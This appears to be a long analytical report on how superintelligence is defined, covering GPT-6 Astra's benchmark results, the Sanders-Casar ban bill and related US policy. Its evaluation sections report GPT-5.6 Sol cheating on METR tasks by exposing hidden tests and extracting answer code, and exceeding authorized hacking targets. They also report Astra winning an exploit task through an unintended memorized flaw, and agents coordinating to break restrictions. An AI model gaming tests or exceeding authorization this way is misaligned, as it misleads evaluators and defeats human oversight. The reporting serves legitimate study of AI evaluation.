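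The tasks are becoming too easy. In January, only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR (2026) took people eight hours or more, and METR now considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable. When Metavert read METR's data on October 6, the last logged update was from May 8, so Astra had no published horizon there a month after its release. The closest evidence is METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What counts as reaching the goal

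METR (2026) caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. On one task, Sol put code in its trial submissions that revealed the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

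| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 by METR's usual rule. If cheating counts as success, Sol can handle tasks that would take a person nearly seven working weeks. To see how the same attempts can give such different results, suppose a model tries ten long tasks, solves three properly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 60% if the examiner ignores the five tasks it cheated on.

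Each of these rules has a drawback. Counting cheats as failures can understate a model's ability, because it might have solved the task honestly if cheating had been impossible. Leaving cheats out removed all the data for several of METR's most informative long tasks, which helps explain why the confidence interval extends to more than five working years. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. METR considers none of the three figures robust, and it relied on other tests and the general trend to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

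A goal-based definition can't settle which figure is right until somebody specifies the goal. In Legg and Hutter's formula, the goal is reward, so a trick that earns the reward is as good as an honest solution. An employer who wants working software would count the same trick as a failure.

The same difficulty affects Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a task in which Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, then took control of the program using a different one it had memorized. This achieved an attacker's goal without demonstrating the ability the task was meant to test. OpenAI warns that exposure to old flaws may have inflated the score. Astra scored 39% on flaws that became public after its knowledge cutoff.

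Mathematicians have had a similar dispute. In October 2025, an OpenAI vice president claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. According to SiliconANGLE, the model had found solutions in published papers that Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the Erdős Problems website, didn't know about. Someone who only wanted the answers would have been satisfied, but GPT-5 had not done anything that mathematicians couldn't.

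Astra may cheat less than Sol. OpenAI gave both models difficult or impossible hacking tasks to see whether they would exceed their instructions. Without its production safeguards, Sol went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time, while Astra never did. OpenAI was testing its own models for one kind of rule-breaking, and it cautions in the system card that an absence of failures does not establish reliability in other settings. The results also don't show how much Astra's time horizon depends on how cheating is treated.

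### Pattern recognition

Few published results compare Astra's faculties with people's, even on the shorter list of pattern recognition, learning, inference and decision-making.

OpenAI reports two results that mostly concern visual pattern recognition. On ScreenSpot-Pro, in which a model locates items in screenshots of professional software, Astra scored 92.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol 76.9%. On a test that uses the printed music of string quartets, graded as 1 minus an error rate, Astra scored 0.84 and Sol 0.19.

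Astra clearly improved, but OpenAI gives no human score for either test. If people who use the software every day can find nearly every item, a score of 92.7% would put Astra near the bottom of that group. Professional musicians would be a suitable reference group for the string quartets. OpenAI reports 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2, which tests abstract patterns, but models may have practiced on many similar puzzles.

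### Learning and long-term memory

The best evidence of Astra's learning is its low action counts on ARC-AGI-3, but those games are short. OpenAI's announcement describes a feature that could help with longer work. In Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, earlier models had to summarize a session whenever it outgrew the amount of text they could take in at once, and each summary could lose details such as why a repair had failed. Astra can instead keep notes and search earlier parts of the session for things it did not write down, though this option was experimental at launch. The feature is a more sophisticated version of the office system's file of notes, so whether it counts as learning would again depend on which faculty-based definition is used.

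Memory aids do not always help as much as they did on ARC-AGI-3. Adamczewski and Bloom report that using an agent with persistent memory, a to-do list and the ability to delegate work did not improve accuracy on an earlier benchmark of open conjectures.

OpenAI also tested how well Astra finds information in very long texts. In its MRCR test, a long conversation contains several nearly identical requests, and the model has to reproduce the response to a particular one. With eight such requests in 512,000 to 1 million tokens (words or parts of words), Astra scored 96.3% and Sol 73.8%. OpenAI gives no human score. Hardly anyone could do this from memory, but Astra doesn't have to either, because its input includes the whole conversation.

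The launch results include no test of what Astra remembers in a new session days later or of whether it improves at a job with practice. An examiner could have one copy of Astra process a firm's invoices for a month, correct its mistakes every day, and on the last day compare it with a fresh copy and with a clerk who had received the same corrections. If the experienced copy did no better than the fresh one, it would have learned nothing that lasted.

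### Inference

TroubleshootingBench provides the clearest comparison with people on inference. Scientists with PhDs wrote 52 laboratory procedures they had used themselves, then introduced mistakes and described how the experiments failed. The test-taker has to work out what went wrong in each of 156 cases. OpenAI gave the questions to 12 other PhD experts, whose 80th-percentile score was 36.4%. Astra scored 48.4%, or 63.5% after an adjustment for questions it refused to answer.

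This is good evidence that Astra outperforms most of a small group of experts at one kind of problem, but it doesn't show that Astra beat the best of them. In a group of 12, the 80th percentile is close to the third-best score, so two experts may have done much better. The test also mixes inference with experience, because a scientist who has made the same mistake before may recognize it without much reasoning. Burnell and colleagues ask for a representative sample of adults, which 12 biologists are not, though the biologists are probably much harder to beat on these questions.

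Astra is less impressive at inferring the results of new experiments. OpenAI gave it measurements for about half of 411 variants of a human protein and asked it to predict the rest. It scored 0.40 on a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average each time. A version trained not to refuse requests scored 0.35, so refusals do not explain the result. OpenAI had judged, based partly on a survey of 14 experts, that the ability might become dangerous at a score of 0.60. That threshold does not measure how well people would predict the same results.

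Other researchers tested how much Astra can work out without writing down its reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts its 50% horizon under this restriction at probably 15 to 40 minutes, meaning Astra has about an even chance of immediately answering a question that would take a person that long. The researchers had predicted that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028. They found much higher scores on tasks that require several steps in sequence, including causal reasoning and puzzles. The estimate is rough because Astra solved so much of the test. Like METR's horizon, it measures how long the tasks take people, not how many people Astra outperforms.

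### Decision-making

The evidence about decision-making is the weakest of the four. OpenAI reports 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench, where Sol scored 18.1%. Both measure the outcome of multi-step work, and their scores don't separate bad choices from other causes of failure, such as misreading a document or forgetting an instruction. OpenAI gives no human results for either test.

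R&D World describes an experiment that gives more specific, though only indirect, evidence about Astra. AI agents with budgets of $3,000 spent six days on research projects. They reviewed the literature, wrote code and ran experiments competently, but repeatedly pursued weak hypotheses and had trouble using reviewers' feedback. Their papers received "reject" and "strong reject" scores. The agents seem to have had most of the skills they needed but poor judgment about what to work on.

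OpenAI also tested Astra on computer tasks chosen to provoke harmful actions. Astra's rate of bad outcomes was 2.4%, compared with 22.0% for Sol. That is useful to know before giving Astra access to a company's files, but the test mostly measures a model's propensity to act harmfully, and a model could avoid harmful actions and still be a poor planner.

A better test would give Astra and a sample of people the same evidence and limited budget. Each might have $3,000 to investigate ten hypotheses, at $300 per experiment. The examiner would know which hypotheses were true and could measure how much each participant spent on a hypothesis after the evidence had gone against it. She could explain each result in plain words, so that misperception or a lack of specialist knowledge would be less likely to affect the score.

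### The verdicts

Astra's results differ too much in quality to combine. "Missing" marks the places where the published results give no usable comparison with people.

| What is judged | Astra's result | Who tested it | Comparison with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Goals:** open mathematics problems at $300 each | 2 of 68 solved | Epoch AI, independently | Ahead of all earlier efforts on two problems; missing at equal cost |
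| **Goals:** software tasks, by human working time | Missing; 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol | METR, with OpenAI's approval to publish | Missing for Astra |
| **Goals:** everyday computer work | 72.6% at about 40 minutes a task | OpenAI | Missing |
| **Faculty:** pattern recognition | 92.7% on screenshots, 0.84 on printed music | OpenAI | Missing |
| **Faculty:** learning within short games | Fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels | ARC Prize, with OpenAI's memory features | Faster than the median person who finished |
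| **Faculty:** learning on the job and long-term memory | Missing; a note-taking feature exists | Nobody, in the published results | Missing |
| **Faculty:** inference | 48.4% on laboratory troubleshooting | OpenAI | Above most of 12 experts, in one field |
| **Faculty:** decision-making | Missing; 59.3% on professional tasks that mix several abilities | OpenAI | Missing |

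## Definitions of superintelligence in United States law and policy

Researchers can leave a verdict on Astra open where evidence is missing, but a regulator must still decide whether a model is legal. In September 2026, two members of Congress introduced a bill that would make it a crime to build superintelligence, so its definition must be clear enough to support a prison sentence. Six days later, President Trump signed an executive order that applies almost the same word to all AI, regardless of ability.

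### Two tests in one definition

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, the day OpenAI released Astra. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. He introduced the Senate version, S. 5493, on September 23, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day.

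The sponsors' release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, gives two tests for artificial superintelligence. An AI meets the first if it "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", and the second if its capabilities are "sufficient" for destroying humanity or disempowering it. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes the bill's own text similarly, but with "domains or tasks" in the first test and, in the second, a system that could both plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Under the bill, a system that meets either test would be illegal.

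The ability test compares a machine with people and resembles a faculty-based definition, though "domains or tasks" could also refer to kinds of work. It is much weaker than dominance, since a machine that exceeded people in nine of ten domains but had no long-term memory would still meet the "most" requirement. It is also weaker than Bostrom's 1998 definition, which requires an intellect "much smarter" than the best human brains. The danger test is goal-based because it concerns what a system could bring about, whatever abilities it uses.

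The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that people who recklessly violate certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison, and that others could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry. Recklessness in American criminal law generally means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk. A court would therefore ask what developers knew while building a model, when they may have had only forecasts of its abilities. Courts can also strike down a criminal law that is too vague for ordinary people to tell what it forbids.

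### Proving that a machine exceeds people

To apply the ability test, a regulator would need a list of domains, a group of people to compare the machine with, and scores for both. The choice of domains alone could decide whether a model is legal. Suppose the regulator lists ten domains and a model exceeds people in five of them, including mathematics, which is not "most". If the regulator splits mathematics into algebra and geometry, and the model is ahead in both, it exceeds people in six of eleven domains and becomes illegal.

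"Human" performance could mean the performance of a typical adult, a typical specialist or the best person alive. A machine can easily beat a typical adult in subjects that few people study, but no random sample of people could show that it beats the best person alive.

With Astra, the result might depend on who bears the burden of proof. Most of its faculties have no published comparison with people, so a prosecutor could hardly prove beyond reasonable doubt that it exceeds people in most domains, and OpenAI would have just as much trouble proving that it doesn't. The bill would put some of this burden on companies. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that they would have to submit plans to a new Department of Artificial Intelligence before development and get its approval before public deployment. The department could withhold approval until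 a company supplied the missing comparisons.

### How the wording changed

Three weeks before introducing the bill, its sponsors described a broader ban. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". A machine that only equaled people would have counted as superintelligent, even if it did so in fewer than half of all domains or tasks. A prosecutor could make a plausible case against Astra under that wording.

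The earlier wording resembles the definition of artificial *general* intelligence (AGI) in another Senate bill, S. 2604. That bill, as quoted on the website Bill Sponsor, refers to systems with the potential to "match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". The same machine could therefore have been an AGI under one bill and a superintelligence under the other. Changing "match or exceed" to "exceeds" partly separates the two terms, but a machine slightly better than people in most domains would still be a superintelligence, though most researchers would call it an AGI.

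The sponsors' wording varied even on September 3. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a release from Sanders's office that day, described the ban as covering systems that "surpass human intelligence" and systems with dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands.

The summary of September 3 also covered any system that people could "easily" modify to reach the required level. The release of September 23 doesn't mention this provision, though it would make a large difference to which systems are covered. The makers of the office system could give it a file of notes in an afternoon, so its poor memory wouldn't exempt it. Changing the harness was enough to bring Astra close to a full score on ARC-AGI-3. A regulator applying this rule would have to test a model with the best software anyone could readily attach to it, and decide how much work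 still counts as easy.

The danger test also became narrower in one respect. The summary gave "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government" as a way of disempowering humanity, but the later release mentions only overthrowing the government. An AI that ran a successful disinformation campaign might undermine a government without coming close to disempowering humanity.

### Proving that a machine could disempower humanity

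Nobody can run the experiment that would settle whether a system meets the danger test, so a regulator would have to rely on indirect evidence. This could include whether the system can break into secure computers, deceive its operators, copy itself to other machines, obtain money or design weapons, and whether it can carry out a whole plan in a simulation. Success would be alarming, but failure would not prove much, because testers may not have found the best way to use the system, just as nobody knew for years how to beat the Go program KataGo.

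Testing each step separately can also mislead. Suppose a plan needs ten steps to succeed, and the system has a 90% chance at each. If the chances are independent and the system can't retry, the plan succeeds about 35% of the time (0.9^10). Improving each step to 99%, which might look minor on any single test, raises this to about 90%. The sponsors also don't specify what chance of success makes a system's capabilities "sufficient". For an outcome this bad, a regulator might reasonably consider 1% too high.

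The answer also depends on the system's surroundings. A model with access to thousands of computers can do more harm than the same model on an isolated one, and better defenses could make a once-dangerous system harmless. The regulator would also have to decide what counts as one system, because a thousand copies of a model might be able to carry out a plan that one copy could not. The September 3 release describes a July incident in which more than 1,000 of OpenAI's agents exchanged messages and worked together to break their restrictions.

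Roll Call reports that the bill would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the capacity to help people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Such capacities are easier to test. For example, researchers could give two groups of people the same harmless laboratory task, let only one group use the model, and measure how much it helps.

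But the capacity to deceive is already common. A language model that can bluff in a card game can deceive humans, even if it rarely does so in ordinary use. Unless the rules define deception narrowly, this part of the bill could apply to models that are far from superintelligent, so the list could matter more in practice than either test.

### Counting training operations

The bill would also pause development of "advanced" AI systems, which it generally defines as those trained with at least 10^25 operations. An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. According to The Standard, companies could not train or modify these systems, or deploy unreleased ones, until the new department was fully staffed and had set safety rules. The department's head would adjust the threshold every year.

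A common estimate for language models is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold. With 120 billion parameters and the same text, it would take about 1.1 × 10^25, just above. A company can do this calculation before training starts, so it can know by then whether the pause applies, which it can't do with the ability test or the danger test.

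The threshold measures the computation that goes into a model rather than what the model can do, and it has no natural connection to human ability. At Bostrom's high estimate of 10^17 operations per second, a brain would perform 10^25 operations in about three years. At Moravec's estimate of 10^14, it would take about 3,200 years.

Training computation also does not account for computation used after training. For example, OpenAI's o3 scored higher on ARC-AGI-1 when it used more computation to answer. Its training was the same in both cases, so its status under a training-based threshold would be the same for both results.

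Better training methods weaken the connection further. Suppose companies need only a third as much computation each year to reach the same ability. A model that takes 3 × 10^25 operations today would take 10^25 next year and about 3.3 × 10^24 the year after, when the pause would no longer cover it. The department could lower the threshold, but the pause would then also cover weaker models that companies had trained less efficiently.

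Training computation is therefore a reasonable way to choose which models to inspect but a poor way to decide which are superintelligent. The sponsors seem to agree, since their definition of superintelligence includes no computation threshold. A system trained with less computation would still be illegal if it met either test.

### An earlier bill and a public statement

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, S. 2938, a year earlier. Congress Docket, an unofficial guide to legislation, summarizes its definition of superintelligence as including long-term autonomous operation and superhuman cognitive performance. The definition also requires the potential to self-modify in ways that could escape human control, and a system must meet all three conditions. The office system could exceed people in most domains and still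 fall outside this definition, because it can't work for long without somebody repeating its instructions.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would require developers of advanced AI systems, defined as those trained with more than 10^26 operations, to take part in a Department of Energy testing program. A developer that refused could not deploy its system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The program would help Congress judge whether AI systems might reach superintelligence, which the bill does not ban, and would develop options for dealing with it, including nationalization.

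A vague definition does less harm in this bill because the companies' duties depend on the number of operations used to train a system. If the testers misjudged how close a system was to superintelligence, Congress would get bad advice, but no one would face prison as a result.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, published the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. The statement has no legal force. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support for doing so and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. It describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. This is the strictest definition in this section, so a ban based on it would cover the fewest machines.

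| Text | Ability required | Relation to danger or control | Use of the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Act, summary of September 3 | Match or exceed people across a broad range | Able to disempower humanity, as an alternative | Ban |
| Ban Act, release of September 23 | Exceed people across most domains | Able to destroy or disempower humanity, as an alternative | Ban |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Superhuman performance and long-term autonomy | Potential to escape control, as an added condition | Testing and advice to Congress |
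| Statement on Superintelligence | Significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | None | Call for a prohibition |

A company could stay within the Statement's limit by building a system that falls just short of outperforming everyone. The company would have violated the Ban Act's ability test long before that point, and might also have violated the danger test. The main reason for having a danger test is that legislators who fear a catastrophe may not want to wait until a machine surpasses people in most domains.

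None of these bills has become law. In early November 2026, S. 5493 was with the Senate commerce committee and H.R. 10538 with the House oversight committee. Legisletter's *S. 2938* listed no action on the Hawley-Blumenthal bill after its referral to the commerce committee in September 2025. All three will lapse unless Congress passes them before its current term ends in January 2027.

The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes the Sanders bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, although several employees of leading AI companies support it. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the bill's sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary".

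### An executive order that changes the name

President Trump signed Executive Order 14434 on September 29, 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes it as an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The new term covers everything that federal law already calls artificial intelligence.

Trump had explained his reasons at the United Nations a week earlier. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes him as saying that the word "artificial" makes intelligence "sound fake", and that "super" is more accurate and sounds much better. The article says he appeared unaware that superintelligence already had a specific meaning. In the same speech, he promised to "encourage" superintelligence, and Casar replied that experts were warning it could kill countless people. The two may have meant different things by the word,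 since Trump's usage covers a program that reads X-rays, which Casar's bill would not ban.

The statutory definition of AI comes from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. It covers any machine-based system that can, for a given set of "human-defined objectives", make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence a real or virtual environment. A spam filter qualifies because people give it the objective of keeping junk out of an inbox, and it decides where each message goes. The definition is goal-based in form, but it sets no standard for how well the system must reach the goal. A filter that catches 5% of junk therefore counts as AI, and as "Super Intelligence" under the order, just as one that catches 99% does.

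The reference to human-defined objectives could become a problem with more capable machines, because one that no longer accepted any objectives from people might arguably fall outside the definition. Sanders and Casar most want to prevent that kind of machine. The definition would still cover a machine that developed other goals, as long as it could work on objectives that people set. It also covers an agent that breaks into another company's computers to pass a test, since the agent is pursuing an objective that people gave it, though by means they did not authorize.

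The order calls for a proposed new definition within 60 days, by November 28, 2026. A proposal could drop the reference to human-defined objectives or add a required level of ability, but only Congress could change the statute. The order would not change the meaning of the Ban Act, because a court would use the Act's own definition. If the bill passed and the order stayed in force, federal documents could call a spam filter "Super Intelligence" while developing "artificial superintelligence" was a federal crime.

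## Whether either kind of definition implies the other

Each kind of definition implies the other under certain conditions, but real machines often fail to meet them. An implication in either direction would let a regulator avoid a lot of testing. If better faculties always led to better results, a regulator could judge what a machine can achieve from its faculty profile alone. A regulator who had measured the results could skip the faculty tests if better results always required better faculties.

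### From better faculties to better results

A machine that surpasses a person in every faculty on a list will get better results at a task if all of the following are true:

- The results depend on no other qualities of the machine or the person.
- Improving any faculty on the list, while the others stay the same, improves the results.
- The machine and the person have the same resources, knowledge and access to the world.

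This is enough because, if we replaced the person's faculties with the machine's one at a time, each replacement would improve the results. After the last replacement, the person would match the machine in every relevant way, so the machine's results must be better than the person's original results.

A machine that surpasses people in every listed faculty can still fail to reach goals more efficiently than they do if the list omits a quality it needs, such as memory in the case of the office system. A longer list may not be enough either, because results also depend on propensities, or how the machine tends to behave. Suppose a machine surpasses every bookkeeper in all ten of Google DeepMind's faculties but cuts corners whenever it expects nobody to check. A firm might get more reliable accounts from an ordinary clerk.

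Improving a faculty can also make results worse. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, notes that a system can learn correctly from a biased sample and end up with worse predictions. Suppose 10% of a firm's customers are unhappy, and a clerk and a machine both start by guessing 20%. They then listen to calls to the complaints line, where 80% of the callers are unhappy. The clerk learns slowly and raises his guess to 30%, while the machine learns quickly and raises its guess to 75%. The machine could correct its mistake through better inference, but only if it knew the calls came from the complaints line.

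Differences in knowledge can outweigh differences in faculties. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives the example of a car driven by AIXI, the agent with the highest possible universal intelligence. Nobody should want to ride in it, because AIXI starts out knowing nothing about Earth, while Google's self-driving system starts out knowing a good deal.

Access matters just as much. Sotos (2021), a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, observes in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* that an intelligence cannot affect anyone's life if it can neither communicate nor move anything. Resources matter too, since a person with a year and a research budget may well achieve more than a brilliant machine with an hour and no money.

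### Pattern recognition and mental simulation

The inference can still be useful despite these failures. Kaj Sotala made a good case for it in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), an early version of a paper published the following year. He drew on research suggesting that human experts rely on pattern recognition and mental simulation. A firefighter usually recognizes a fire as a familiar type and knows at once what to do. When the situation is unfamiliar, she simulates it in her head. She might imagine attaching a rescue harness at different points on someone's body and consider whether each would put dangerous force on the body.

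Machines have room to improve on people at both. According to research that Sotala cites, human mental simulations contain only about three causes and six steps. For example, one professor used inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange to predict how Poland's economy would respond to the end of socialism. He expected unemployment to rise from under 1% to perhaps 10%, but it rose more slowly, probably because the government closed fewer unproductive plants than it had said it would. A machine could run a simulation with thousands of variables and, after a mistake like this, add the government's caution to them.

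Forecasting contests provide some evidence that better thinking leads to better results. In the Good Judgment Project, participants estimated the probability of events such as a North Korean missile launch. The best, known as superforecasters, outperformed professional intelligence analysts who could read classified reports, so their thinking more than made up for their worse access to information. The superforecasters scored 0.25 in the first year and the other participants 0.37, on a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing gets 0.5. A forecaster could score 0.25 by always giving the actual outcome a probability of about 65%, and 0.37 by giving it about 57%. The superforecasters also predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days away.

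Results also seem to keep improving at the top of the human range. Sotala cites a study that followed people in the top 1% of ability for decades. In the lowest quarter of this group, 20% earned a doctorate and 0.4% got tenure at a top-50 American university. In the highest quarter, the figures were 32% and 3%.

All this evidence comes from comparisons between people, who have similar bodies, live in the same world and learn much the same things at school. The conditions for the inference therefore hold fairly well, but they may not when one of the competitors is a machine. The study of talented people also can't rule out that the most able had better opportunities.

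Sotala accepts that prediction has limits. Weather forecasts are less accurate for more distant dates because small errors in the first measurements grow. Experts who made long-range political forecasts did no better than people who merely read the newspapers. The twentieth century would have been very different if Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been born girls, and nobody in the nineteenth century could have predicted their sex. People also need feedback to become experts. Weather forecasters soon find out whether they were right and become good at their work, while intelligence analysts often never find out and generally perform poorly. In a field that nobody can predict, a machine with superior faculties would do no better than people, just as it could only draw at tic-tac-toe.

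But there is no reason for these limits to lie at the human level. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork before modern meteorology, so better methods can make a field more predictable. Sotala suggests that the behavior of individuals may be such a field, since simple programs could already judge personality from Facebook "likes" slightly better than a person's friends could. He concludes that a machine could not plan for every possibility in advance but could still respond to events better than people, as a strong player wins a game without knowing at the start how it will go. His argument makes it likely that better faculties would produce better results in many fields, but not certain that they would in any particular one.

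### From better results to better faculties

The reverse inference is simpler because a faculty test is itself an environment, in which the examiner asks questions and rewards right answers. A machine that outperforms people in every environment therefore outperforms them on every faculty test.

One might object that a high score doesn't prove that a machine has the faculty. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) proves a version of this for agents and environments that involve no chance. For any agent in any single environment, another agent can earn exactly the same total reward by replaying the first agent's actions and ignoring everything it observes. So no single environment can measure intelligence, and a program that replays the right answers can get full marks on a fixed test of memory or reasoning.

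The inference still holds despite this objection because it assumes superiority in *every* environment, including every variation of the test. If the examiner changes one question, the replayed answer will be wrong. The tests also have to include ones that turn off external tools, such as the office system's file of notes.

Few machines, if any, could meet such a strong assumption. If "every environment" means every computable one, none can, because Leike and Hutter proved that no policy dominates another across all of them. Their result also weakens an earlier claim for AIXI. Hutter had proved in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. He considered this a minimum requirement for an ideal agent. But if no policy dominates another, every policy meets that requirement,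 including one that does nothing.

Most goal-based definitions instead use an average, and a higher average doesn't imply superiority in any particular faculty. Hutter noted that an agent designed for one environment can beat AIXI there, though it will probably do worse elsewhere. He also thought that a large improvement in many environments could be worth a small loss in a few. If those few include the memory tests, the machine with the higher average will have the worse memory.

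### Two machines and four faculties

The two kinds of definition can classify the same machine differently, as an example with two imaginary machines shows. The scores below are relative to the best person at each faculty, who scores 1.

| | Pattern recognition | Learning | Inference | Decision-making | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine X | 3.0 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 9.0 | 0.6 |
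| Machine Y | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.46 | 1.1 |

A definition based on these four faculties would count Y as superhuman but not X, because X is worse at learning than the best person. Which machine gets better results depends on how the faculties combine in a task. If strengths offset weaknesses, the result might be the product of the four scores, in which case X leads by 9.0 to 1.46. If the weakest faculty limits the result, only the lowest score matters, and Y leads by 1.1 to 0.6.

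The search for new battery materials is closer to a product. A machine that finds three times as many promising materials can succeed while learning less from each failure, because it has more materials to try and a laboratory test will identify the good ones. Searching for mathematical proofs is similar if a computer can check them. In both cases, failures use up time and money but do no other harm, and a single success can make up for all of them.

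A minimum is a better model of work in which every step has to go right. A pilot facing an unfamiliar fault has a few minutes to read the instruments, learn how the damaged aircraft responds, work out the cause and choose what to do. If X learns too slowly how the aircraft now handles, it will fail however well it reads the instruments. The minimum also matters in a contest where the opponent can look for a weakness, as the people who beat KataGo did.

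Many jobs change from one kind to the other. X could process a firm's invoices faster and more accurately than Y while the rules stay the same. But when the tax authority introduces a new form, the firm might be better off with Y until X has learned it.

Fourati argues that a person with an extreme deficit in one ability usually has trouble functioning in general, which favors rules closer to the minimum. But X's weakness is not extreme. In the family of means that he uses, X stays ahead of Y until the exponent p falls to about −2, well below the range from −1 to 1 that he averages over. The product of X's scores would fall below Y's only if X's learning score dropped from 0.6 to less than 0.1.

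The product also depends on how the examiner measures each faculty. Suppose the best person recognizes 90% of the faces in a test and a machine recognizes 99%. The machine is 1.1 times as good if the examiner counts successes, but ten times as good if she counts mistakes. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) raises a related problem with IQ scores. An increase from 50 to 55 looks small on a scale designed for people, but it might be a major improvement for an AI. Comparing the lowest score with 1 partly avoids this problem, because a machine that recognizes more faces than the best person also makes fewer mistakes, so it scores above 1 either way.

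### Can intelligence have a single scale?

X and Y are hard to rank because no rule for combining their scores suits every task. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) that the same problem affects every attempt to put intelligence on one scale. They start from a goal-based definition close to Legg and Hutter's, in which intelligence is more general if it works for a wider range of goals and environments.

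They add that there are a great many possible goals and environments, and no natural way to sort them into types or decide how much each type should count. One scoring system might give a machine 3.56 for intelligence, but another, about equally plausible, system would give a very different number. A single score would still be informative if a system that was good at one thing were usually good at the rest. They doubt this, particularly in comparisons between species or between people and machines, so they think reducing everything to one number would discard most of the information.

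They also think our usual idea of general intelligence favors the tasks and environments that suit us. People would achieve very little in the deep sea or in interstellar space, and we can't calculate a hundred digits of pi in our heads. We don't conclude from this that we lack general intelligence, so we should be equally careful about concluding that machines lack it when they fail in situations they were not built for.

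Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange intelligence" because its combination of strengths and weaknesses is unfamiliar to us. An image classifier may label thousands of photographs correctly and then mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. People also fall for optical illusions, so Chilson and Schwitzgebel don't think one absurd error disproves a machine's intelligence, though critics often take such mistakes as proof that the program understands nothing. They also don't think a high IQ score establishes that a machine can do much besides IQ tests. They would drop the sequence of narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence, and they expect machines to become extremely capable while people remain better at some things.

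Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument is convincing about X and Y but is weaker when one system is better at everything. Y surpasses the best person in all four faculties, so it scores higher under any positive weights. They could reply that somebody also had to choose the four faculties, and that Y might be worse than people at a fifth. That is a good reason to state which faculties a comparison includes, but the comparison is still informative about those four.

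The best reply from defenders of a single scale is that the scale doesn't need to be precise. Genewein and colleagues see no need to say exactly where AGI or ASI begins on their continuum, as long as the two are far apart. They add that a specialized program may beat AIXI on a particular set of tests, but that AIXI, given the same training data, will eventually overtake it as the set broadens.

This reply works best for large differences, on which most reasonable scales will agree. An examiner can check for agreement by varying the weights in a weighted average of the four scores. If the three faculties other than learning get equal weight, X leads Y unless learning counts for more than about 74% of the total. But Chollet's definition, which is among the most influential in the field, treats learning as the whole of intelligence, and that would put Y ahead.

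Genewein and colleagues' own scale has a similar weakness, because its rankings depend on the choice of reference machine, which they acknowledge may matter in practice. The scale therefore supports the claim that some systems are far more capable than others across a very wide range of tasks, but it does not support a ranking of every pair of systems.

A continuum can also have more than one dimension. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) describes intelligence as a space with many dimensions, such as memory, timescale and the ability to adapt, in which a bacterium, a crow, a child and a language model each occupy a different region. Intelligence still comes in degrees on this view, but "more intelligent" has a clear meaning only when one system is ahead in every dimension or when somebody chooses which dimensions matter.

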